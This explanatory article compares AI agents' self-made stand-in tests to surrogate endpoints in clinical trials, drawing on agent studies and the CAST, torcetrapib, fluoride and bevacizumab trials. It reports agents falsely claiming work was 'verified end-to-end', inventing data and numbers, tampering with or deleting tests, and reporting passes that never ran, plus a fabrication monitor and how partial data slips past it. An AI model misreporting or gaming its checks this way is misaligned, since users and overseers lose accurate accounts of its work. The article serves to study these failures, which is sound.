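# Agents that build their own stand-in tests when real verification is unavailable

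## What a stand-in check is and how it resembles a surrogate endpoint

A stand-in check is a check that an AI agent makes or chooses for itself in place of one that would show directly whether its work succeeded. It closely resembles a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial instead of the outcome patients care about, such as living longer.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payment service. When a connection times out, the service resends the payment request, and some customers pay twice. The agent rewrites the retry code. To verify the repair, it would have to send payments through the payment provider's live system, but it has no credentials for that. Instead, it writes a small program that imitates the provider, connects the repaired code to it, forces a timeout and confirms that the customer is charged only once. The agent reports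 that the repair works. The repair may work, but the agent has tested it only against its own imitation of the provider.

### Tests and trials

An agent here is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as answering questions. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) describe coding agents as systems that break a goal into steps, call tools such as compilers, run code and refine their output with little human help.

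*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. In the paper's example, a tester enters 1900 into a function that returns "true" for leap years, and the function returns "false". That is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the tester has to know that rule to judge the output. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

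Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a person would cite to defend the verdict, which might be a written specification, a second implementation, an earlier version of the program, or nothing beyond what a model absorbed in training. Two tests that look identical can differ in this respect. In the payment example, the agent's test has some outside support if the agent took its rule about repeated requests from the provider's documentation, but much less if it recalled how such providers usually behave. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict. This is a conceptual claim, and they did not measure error rates to support it.

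Programmers call the imitation provider a mock. Mocks are ordinary good practice because they make tests fast and repeatable. But as Hora and Robbes point out, a passing test with a mock guarantees success only if the mock matches the real thing, and it tends to stop matching as the real code changes. In their sample of more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, 36% of the agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. These figures don't show how many of the agents' mocks replaced something the agent could not reach.

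In a clinical trial, researchers give one group of patients a treatment and a comparison group a placebo or another treatment, usually assigning people at random. They then compare the groups on an endpoint, which is a precisely defined variable. Ideally the endpoint is the true outcome, which the standard American glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), describes as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of that outcome. It has no value to the patient in itself, but researchers use it because they expect it to predict the benefit or harm that does matter. For example, patients rarely feel their blood pressure, but doctors lower it to prevent strokes and heart attacks.

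The glossary distinguishes validated surrogates from "reasonably likely" ones, which have a good rationale but too little clinical data, and from candidates still under evaluation. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, use a similar ranking and add that a surrogate is valid only for a specific disease setting and class of treatments, so evidence from one class may not apply to another. Relying on a poor surrogate can be fatal; in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that doctors prescribed because they suppressed irregular heartbeats tripled the death rate.

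### Why the real check may be missing

Researchers use surrogate endpoints because measuring true outcomes takes many patients, long follow-up and a lot of money, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020). *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* also cites rare events, ethical constraints and logistics as reasons.

An agent uses a stand-in check for much the same reasons. It may not have access to the live system or the device the program will run on. It may lack the data, such as the customer records that triggered the original fault. A full test may take more computing time than the user will pay for. The result may also come too late, as when a repair is meant to stop a crash that happens about once a month.

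A real test may also do damage, as when testing a payment system charges a real card. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, give an example from an experiment on how best to make agents check their work. The task was to set up a code repository that publishes a website whenever someone pushes a change to it. One agent, which had been told to verify the result, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, and this also deleted the script that did the publishing. The agent rebuilt what it could but failed the official grading, while the same model passed without the instruction to verify.

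### The correspondence

The comparison with medicine depends on matching the parts consistently.

| Clinical trial | Agent's task | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The agent's change | The rewritten retry code |
| Surrogate endpoint | The result of the stand-in check | The imitation provider records one charge |
| True outcome | The work does what the user needs | Customers pay once |
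| One trial | One task | This repair |

The second and third rows can differ, so separate symbols are useful. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, uses *y* for whether the agent's solution is correct and *z* for the outcome of the agent's own check. The probability that correct work passes the check is then Pr(*z* = no error | *y* = 1). A user who has only the agent's report needs the reverse probability, that the work is correct given that the check passed.

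Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, offer a way to see exactly what the imitation provider leaves out. They write R for what the user requires, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and P for the program. The work is right when two conditions hold:

- P satisfies S.
- S and W together guarantee R.

In the payment example, R is that nobody pays twice. S might be that a retry carries the same identifying key as the original request, and W that the provider ignores a second request with a key it has already seen. The imitation provider is W written as code. When the tests pass, the agent has evidence that P satisfies S but none about W, because the agent itself supplied W. Sion and April call the distance between W and the real environment the model gap, and they argue that verification alone cannot close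 it; someone has to look at the running system. Their example release report, also about payments, has a line marked "not verified" for simultaneous retries across several copies of the service, which the test environment did not model.

A developer with access to the real service can measure how faithfully a simulator imitates it. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of simulated services, sets two standards for this. The looser one requires the simulator's responses to match the real service's in structure and status codes, and the stricter one also requires the values that the calling program reads to be right. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office applications for testing agents, compares its mocks with recordings from real accounts and lists the kinds of mismatch to look for. Most concern the shape of the data, such as extra fields, but a mock may also follow the wrong logic about what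 changes after a request, which is more serious for a payment system. Both methods need recordings or code from the real service, which an agent without access may not have.

### Four things behind a reported pass

When an agent reports that its work passed a check, any of four quite different things may have happened.

**A direct but partial check** observes the real thing but covers only some of what the user required. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library and scored the results with 222 hidden tests of its behaviour. In six runs, the agents had no access to those tests and had to verify the work themselves. They wrote unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, but these did not cover the table's interactive behaviour. Each library was missing between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours.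 The real check was available. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

A check can also cover too short a time. For a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), researchers made a database fault return about once a second, whatever the agent did. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test write that succeeded just before the fault returned, then reported the fault resolved. The researchers designed this test to check their grading, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work.

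A **surrogate check** tests something that the agent expects to predict what the user required, instead of testing the requirement itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a clear case in records of real use. A plugin was hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt it and ran an initialization test with a mock client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should "start normally". The user tried it immediately, and it hung.

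Whether a check is partial or a surrogate depends on what the user asked for, and one test can be both. The agent's payment test checks the retry code directly and the provider only by proxy. One can find out which kind of check a test is by disabling the thing it is meant to check and seeing whether the result changes. Ma and colleagues did this in runs where the agents could use the 222 tests during development. Two of the resulting products passed all 222. When the researchers switched off the resizing code in one product's library, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. When they did the same in the other product, all 29 still passed, because the agent had put the working code in a demonstration page and left the library unused. The tests were therefore a direct check on the first library but at best a surrogate for the second.

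**A check that never ran** can leave the same words in a report as one that did. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), an analysis of organizations that run many agents, describes software that accepts an agent's work if the text contains "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running any tests. A similar problem arises when a test runs but checks almost nothing. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests in code that agents submitted, reports that the share of new test files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent. A test without a strong oracle may catch a crash but will usually miss a wrong answer.

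**Tampering** means altering or evading a test that someone else supplied. For example, the company might provide a test that expects one charge, and the agent might change the expected number to two. Sion and April cite experiments in which the tests contradicted the written task, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined basic operators, the symbols a program uses for operations such as comparing two values.

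Only a partial check or a surrogate check can be acceptable evidence, because in both the agent observed something, and a reader can ask how that observation relates to the true outcome. A check that never ran produces no observation. Tampering with a test produces a result, but the result no longer measures what the test's author meant to measure. An agent that could run no useful check can still honestly report the work as unverified.

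### Where the comparison is loose

A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result, is measured in the patient who took the drug, whereas a check against an imitation provider doesn't measure the real provider. In that respect the check is more like an animal study, and it gives the agent weaker evidence than the word "surrogate" suggests.

Trials and tasks also differ in scale. A drug trial follows many patients and has a comparison group, while a task usually yields one piece of work and one verdict. Evidence on whether a type of check predicts success therefore has to come from many tasks. Software can supply that evidence faster, because the true outcome often arrives within minutes, as it did for the user with the plugin, while a drug trial may need years.

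The largest difference is who chooses the measurement. In a drug trial, researchers choose the endpoint, normally before they see results. An agent writes the check for its own work, often after seeing that work, and can revise either or both until they agree, so a pass is weaker evidence. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. The pattern passed 32 of the agent's own tests and failed 1. The agent decided that the failing test had the wrong expectation and rewrote the tests, and the pattern then passed all 39. The agent may well have been right about that one test, but the pattern missed any date that came before the address on its line. None of the 39 tests exposed this, and the work failed the official grading.

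## How agents replace a check they cannot run

An agent usually substitutes a stand-in for the real check in four steps. Something prevents the real check, the agent notices this or doesn't, it runs something else, and it treats the result as an answer to the original question. In the payment example, the agent goes wrong only at the last step, when it reports that the repair works, but other agents go wrong earlier.

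### From a blocked check to an answer

The obstacle to running a check is often mundane. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and other environmental data. One data service needed an access token that a person had to create and renew. When the token expired mid-run, the service's data silently dropped out of the analysis. An archive charged for downloads, and agents could not complete the payment step without a person.

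In scientific research, the real check may not exist while the agent is working. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that automate parts of research. Nine run in a closed loop, using the results of one round to plan the next. Seven of the nine only re-run experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claim that it validates its findings but offer no external check. The ninth system has an external check, but the system predates language-model agents.

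Whether an agent notices the problem depends partly on what its tools return. In one system that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe, a software change broke the component that searched the scientific literature. The component reported each crash as "no relevant documents found", so the agent assumed there were no relevant papers and answered without any literature. The developers discovered this only later, when they found 28 identical errors in the logs.

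An agent that notices it cannot run a check has to choose a substitute it can run with the time, data and hardware it has. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight agents, each a model paired with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and files. In one task, an agent tested a much smaller version of a vision system that helps a robot pick objects out of bins. It used an ordinary processor, images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of 4056 by 3040, and 12 passes through the training data instead of 139. The small version failed on all 50 test bins, and the agent concluded that the hypothesis was false, although the original paper's method succeeds 82–91% of the time. A stand-in test can therefore lead an agent to reject a good idea, as well as to accept bad work.

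The last step is easy to miss because it looks like ordinary reporting. One of the climate systems had to estimate how many days a year would bring dangerous humid heat. It had assembled only monthly averages, which can't be used to count days, but its report drew conclusions about days anyway. The developers have since made the system check that it has the right kind of data before it answers.

### Offline checks in place of a run

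Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes mistakes from everyday work inside the company. Anthropic sampled 886 uses of a nearly final version, had Claude find and group the mistakes, and then chose examples to publish. The counts therefore depend on Claude's judgment, and the published cases are not a random sample.

In one case, a user asked the agent to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. Without running the code, the agent checked that the steps connected properly and that each piece of code would receive the right type of data, and it simulated the rules about what each part may do. It should also have run the workflow. Instead, it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow at once, and it failed. Anthropic put 16 of the 886 uses in the same cluster, for work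 that the agent reported as done or verified when it wasn't.

If one of the offline checks had failed, the agent would have known that something was wrong. But a pass couldn't rule out faults that appear only when the workflow runs, and this fault was one of them. "End-to-end" usually means a run from the first step to the last, so the phrase described the check that the agent had left out.

The agent could have run the real check here. It had a tool for running the workflow and observing the result, as it acknowledged after the failure, and Anthropic labels the case "skipped cheap verification". An agent can thus substitute its own check even when nothing blocks the real one.

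### One signal in place of overall health

In the second case from Anthropic, a user switched on a change to software that people were already using and asked the agent to monitor the release. After about six minutes, the agent reported that the release looked healthy, with "no error movement at all so far". An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. But it had been searching the logs for one error name, and 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

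Once people knew about the incident, the agent first estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests. The true figure was around a million. The agent had counted a log entry that requests produce only when they finish normally. Requests that hung until the user gave up, or until they reached a one-hour limit, never produced that entry, so the worst failures were the most likely to be missing from the count.

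The agent also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live. It had copied this claim from a second agent's notes without comparing the times, and corrected the error only when the user questioned it. Anthropic placed 41 of the 886 uses in this cluster, which covers stating an unverified guess as fact. Here too, it judged that a proper check would have taken little effort.

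A single signal can be a reasonable stand-in when any serious failure would change it. The agent had no reason to think the error name it chose met that condition. It could have looked for a rise in errors of any kind, which at least would not have required guessing the fault's name in advance.

### Synthetic data in place of missing data

Some agents generate the data they can't obtain. During early development of a system that assesses climate risks, Kuznetsov and colleagues found that it was using invented climatologies, which are tables of a place's long-term average conditions. The system published them with high confidence and cited real datasets it hadn't used to produce them. The developers then banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must now return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

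Kuznetsov and colleagues found related behavior in the group's agent for analyzing climate simulations. After a download failed, the agent filled variables with random numbers and named the variables as if they held real model output. The developers added a program that inspects the agent's code and stops it when this pattern appears, which has since caught real cases. When the agent encountered an archive that charged for downloads, it invented the data it couldn't buy, and a person noticed only when reading the final response. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against using their catalogue to estimate how often such incidents occur, because they recorded incidents as they came across them.

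A programmer can generate synthetic data with a known pattern to test whether analysis code finds it. But the result can't show whether the pattern exists in the world, because the programmer put it there. In one run in the study by Fei and colleagues, an agent was testing how accurately various models could detect slipping, and the result depended on how strong it made the slip signal. Accuracy reached 100% on its first synthetic dataset. The agent then made a second dataset with a much weaker signal, on which no model exceeded 85%, and reported that it had refuted the hypothesis. It had considered whether its synthetic data might be harder than real data, called this "plausible" and dismissed it.

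Fei and colleagues found circular validation in 69.0% of 800 runs. In circular validation, an agent tests a model on data the agent generated or relies on a similar shortcut. An AI judge labeled the runs using each one's code, data and logs. On 50 runs that human experts also labeled, the judge's agreement with them across all types of failure was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for circular validation alone, so the 69.0% is a rough figure.

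### Invented inputs in a real analysis

An agent can also apply a sound method to numbers it has invented. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that set out to combine the results of earlier studies, in a meta-analysis of how different doses affect weight gain. When it tried to read one study, the tool replied that the figures were in images it could not read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then wrote code to "reconstruct" the average weight gains from scraps of the text and an assumed baseline of about 2,800 grams.

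The agent pooled the studies using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. It reported an effect of +0.29 at a dose of 5% and a statistically significant effect of −2.55 at 15% (*p* = 0.047). These statistics account only for chance variation in the studies' measurements, not for the possibility that nobody made some of them. Fei and colleagues note that other inputs were genuine and that the agent labeled the step as reconstruction, but they still class the result as fabricated because the conclusion about dose depended on the invented values.

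A milder case involved the climate impact of argan oil. The agent could not find figures for the energy needed to press the oil, and the most relevant paper was behind a paywall. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead, set some other values itself, and listed the substitution among the limitations. A reader can question this substitution, for example by asking whether argan kernels take more energy to press than rapeseed, which would not be possible with a number that had no source.

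### What agents do when a tool fails

Collections of cases show that agents make these substitutions, but they can't isolate what triggers them. To do that, researchers have to break an agent's tools on purpose. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) did this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* with four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

They wrote 30 tasks with known answers and gave the agents eight tools for jobs such as reading files, querying databases and making web requests. In each faulted run, they made one particular tool call fail in one of nine ways. Three of the faults were temporary, so a retry had a 50% chance of working, and the other six persisted. Every task had another route to the answer. They ran each task three times with each fault that applied to it, which gave 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in all.

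A separate model graded each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. In an honest failure, the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated wrong or unsupported values, even if it did not invent them deliberately. In one example, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the "total revenue across all rows", when the right answer was $48,750.

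The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of faulted runs, fabricated in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate (5.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B the highest (25.9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at recovering from faults did not guarantee honesty about failure. Results also varied greatly with the type of fault.

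| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
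| Program exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or resource not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

When agents received partial data and failed to get the right answer, they fabricated an answer 63% of the time, compared with 16% when they failed after a plain refusal of permission. The 38.3% figure may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, the tool's output contained nothing that the fault could degrade.

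Kaynar and colleagues then tested whether the content of the tool's response caused the fabrication, changing only what the tool returned and keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The difference between partial data and the unavailability message was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

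In the mechanism they call **silent ingestion**, the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. As evidence, they report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried three times or more. This comparison is weak evidence, much weaker than the experiment with the changed responses, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so those runs all fall into the low-retry group. When access was plainly denied, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

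Two more experiments fit the same explanation. When the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Reasoning apparently gave them a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues also added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the agents were refused permission. But the instruction is little use to an agent that doesn't know data is missing, and with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

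### Adding a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also tried adding a second, stronger model to supervise the agent. Once an error had appeared, this monitor reviewed each step and could suggest a correction. It also checked the final answer. An early version simply judged whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. In the later version, ordinary code does most of the final check:

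- It looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output and objects if none of them appears there.
- If the answer states no value that the code can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
- For sums, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved.

The model then checks only whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task. If the model flags a mismatch, the agent can revise its answer once.

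With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the model's final judgment, correct answers were at 54.7% and fabrication was at 13.4%. Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with the monitor, although it also fabricated less.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It began reviewing steps only after an error, and partial data doesn't cause one, so in 224 of 324 such runs it never acted. The final check could miss partial data too. In the revenue example, $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received, so repeating the calculation would confirm it. The monitor's check is itself a surrogate, since it tests whether an answer agrees with what the tools returned, while the user wants to know whether the answer is true.

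This experiment measured fabricated answers, and the agents did not write tests for their own work, so its percentages don't measure how often a self-made test is wrong. The four agents were also weaker than the model that supervised them, and stronger models may behave differently. The importance of a visible failure plausibly carries over to self-made tests. An agent without credentials for a payment system gets a refusal, which is hard to mistake for a payment. If the agent builds an imitation provider, it gets a normal-looking response, and nothing in the test's output shows that the provider isn't real.

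### Why agents substitute

Failure to notice is the explanation with the best experimental support, because Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned and the fabrication rate changed with it. But it can't explain every case. The agent doing the meta-analysis had received a message that the numbers were unreadable. One of the climate agents took a land mask, which separates land from sea, from the wrong dataset and admitted the shortcut in a code comment.

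Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of runs the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered its conclusion without revising it. In one run, the agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's energy load with a neural network and found the simple model 22.4% better. The agent wrote in its own review that the network was "almost certainly broken" and that the finding was "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. They have less confidence in their labels for this group of failures than in the rest, so the exact percentage matters less than the general finding that agents can notice a problem without acting on it.

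Agents may also substitute because the stand-in takes less effort. This fits the robot-vision task, where the agent blamed the poor result on the reductions it had made. It fits the energy-load task badly, because one extra line of code would have supplied a usable comparison. The real check also required little effort in both of Anthropic's cases. Even a small saving may be enough, but none of these studies tested this by varying the effort the real check required. Fei and colleagues gave every run a fixed limit on time and text, and say they can't rule out pressure on resources as a cause of some failures.

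A third possibility is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, so they learn to produce something that looks finished. The evidence is indirect. Six of the eight agents in the study by Fei and colleagues used the same harness and differed only in the model. On the same 100 tasks, the judge found fabricated results in 3 runs each for two of those models and in 36 for another. Anthropic also reports that a successor, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. How developers build a model therefore matters, but the differences could come from general ability as much as from the reward. In its system card for the earlier model, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in ordinary use, but doesn't connect this with the revenue workflow or the release.

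None of these studies tested the explanation directly, which would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards for an honest "I could not verify this". The scores in the study by Fei and colleagues show how such a reward could go wrong, although they come from an evaluation rather than from training. The maximum score was 1. Runs that delivered no result scored 0, while the meta-analysis with invented values scored 0.21. Another agent scored 1 after claiming to have cross-checked its findings against a catalogue of 44 items that its code never created.

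## Treatments that improved the measurement and failed the patient

Doctors relied on substitute measurements long before AI agents did, and trials that counted deaths, fractures and infections show that this sometimes harmed patients. The best-known of these trials is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1987.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

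After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Patients who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year. Half of these deaths were usually sudden, and doctors presumed that a disturbance of the heart's rhythm had caused them. If premature beats led to the fatal disturbance, a drug that suppressed them ought to save lives. Doctors could check whether a drug suppressed the beats by having the patient wear a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that counted them.

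Some evidence supported this reasoning. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) recounts earlier studies in which frequent premature beats predicted death even among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Beta-blockers, which steady the heart's rhythm, had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they have many other effects, so their success didn't show that steadier rhythm had saved anyone. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had found a significant benefit, and several hadn't shown even a trend toward one. Researchers had reason to discount those trials, because most were small, many included patients without frequent premature beats, and some may have used the wrong drugs or doses.

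The institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients. The study showed that doctors could use the recordings to adjust doses and that patients would keep taking the drugs, but it was too small to detect any effect on mortality.

The full trial began at 27 clinical centers, which planned to enroll 4,400 patients. Patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors then tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and checked the recordings. Only patients whose premature beats were suppressed by a drug went on to the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received. According to the investigators' *Preliminary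 report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the drug-testing phase by March 30, 1989, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and entered the main comparison.

This selection makes the trial an unusually clean test of whether improving the surrogate helped patients, because every patient in the comparison had already shown the improvement doctors were looking for.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The ratio of the death rates was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The ratio was 3.6 for deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests together, with 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. Later accounts give higher ratios for mortality. Maloney puts the increase at 2.7 times, although he cites the same 56 and 22 deaths, and Fleming and Powers write that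 the drugs "tripled the death rate", which is too high for deaths from all causes.

In the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research. The death rate on the drugs was about 2.4 times the rate on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
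|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

So the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. They also increased deaths from other heart problems, mostly because more patients on the drugs died of shock after another heart attack (11, compared with 3 on placebo). The investigators could not explain the increase.

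Fainting, chest pain, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so these milder problems gave no warning of the deaths. A doctor who checked the recordings and asked patients how they felt would have had little reason to stop the drug. The deaths would not have stood out in a single practice either, since these patients were at some risk anyway. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives survival at one year as 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs, a difference of one patient in 20 that took a comparison group to detect.

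### What followed

The trial's independent safety board reviewed the deaths on April 11, 1989, and within two weeks the investigators had orders to stop both drugs. Many doctors learned of this from newspapers and television, at the same time as their patients. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors were also using them to suppress harmless-looking premature beats. According to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs could cause arrhythmias. The FDA now urged doctors to reserve them for immediately life-threatening cases. One can't calculate a national death toll by applying the trial's death rates to all 200,000 users, because many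 of them had other rhythm disorders and no recent heart attack.

Moricizine had not yet shown excess deaths, so the investigators kept testing it in a second phase, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to enroll higher-risk patients and narrowed the enrollment window to 4 to 90 days after a heart attack. They had to stop this phase early as well. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or nothing. Over the longer term, arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests with moricizine and 42 with placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. By then the investigators estimated that a completed trial had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit.

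Evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for one, comes from a particular class of use, and doctors may have generalized too far from CAST. The trial changed practice in cardiology, and guidelines extended its warning to related drugs and to people with many other kinds of damaged or thickened heart muscle, whom CAST had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts the warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart but calls the wider extension a "major interpretive error". *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that few of CAST's patients had had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed, as most would today, and attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood.

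### Three other drugs

**Torcetrapib** had stronger evidence behind it than the drugs in CAST. Statins, an older class of drug, lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and trials had shown that the reduction predicted fewer deaths. Torcetrapib lowered LDL further and greatly raised HDL ("good") cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease either a statin alone or a statin with torcetrapib. After a year, those taking torcetrapib had HDL levels 72% higher than at the start and LDL levels 25% lower. But 93 of them died, compared with 59 of those taking the statin alone, and the sponsor stopped the trial early.

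Fleming and Powers suggest that torcetrapib acted on a hormone system that controls blood pressure and so caused harm that measuring cholesterol could not detect. In a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming calls the mistake "bridging", which means validating a surrogate with one class of drugs and then relying on it for another. The earlier evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate was also less uniform than it looked. A pooled analysis of 50 trials of treatments that preceded most statins found that the treatments lowered LDL by about 10% without improving overall survival. They reduced deaths from heart disease, but deaths from other causes rose.

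**Fluoride** raised bone density in women with osteoporosis but did not reduce their fractures. Osteoporosis makes bones less dense and easier to break, so doctors hoped that making them denser would prevent fractures. In a four-year trial at the Mayo Clinic and a second center, 202 women with osteoporosis and at least one spinal fracture took calcium with either fluoride or a placebo. Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group. That group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. Fractures elsewhere in the skeleton were clearly more common with fluoride, at 72 compared with 24. A density scan measures a bone's mineral content, but a bone's strength also depends on its structure, and fluoride produces bone with an abnormal structure.

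**Bevacizumab**, a drug that restricts a tumor's blood supply, delayed the progression of advanced breast cancer but did not significantly lengthen patients' lives. In the E2100 trial, 722 patients received chemotherapy with or without it. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab doubled the median from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008 based on the improvement in progression-free survival. In later trials, the drug delayed progression by less and again did not significantly lengthen patients' lives, and the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

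This case is less damning than the other two. Nobody showed that bevacizumab increased deaths, and the survival figures are consistent with a small benefit. Some patients might value extra months without tumor growth if they felt better during them, but a scan doesn't measure how a patient feels. The drug also had serious side effects, which made it harder to justify without a clear gain in survival or quality of life.

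### A benefit that the marker missed

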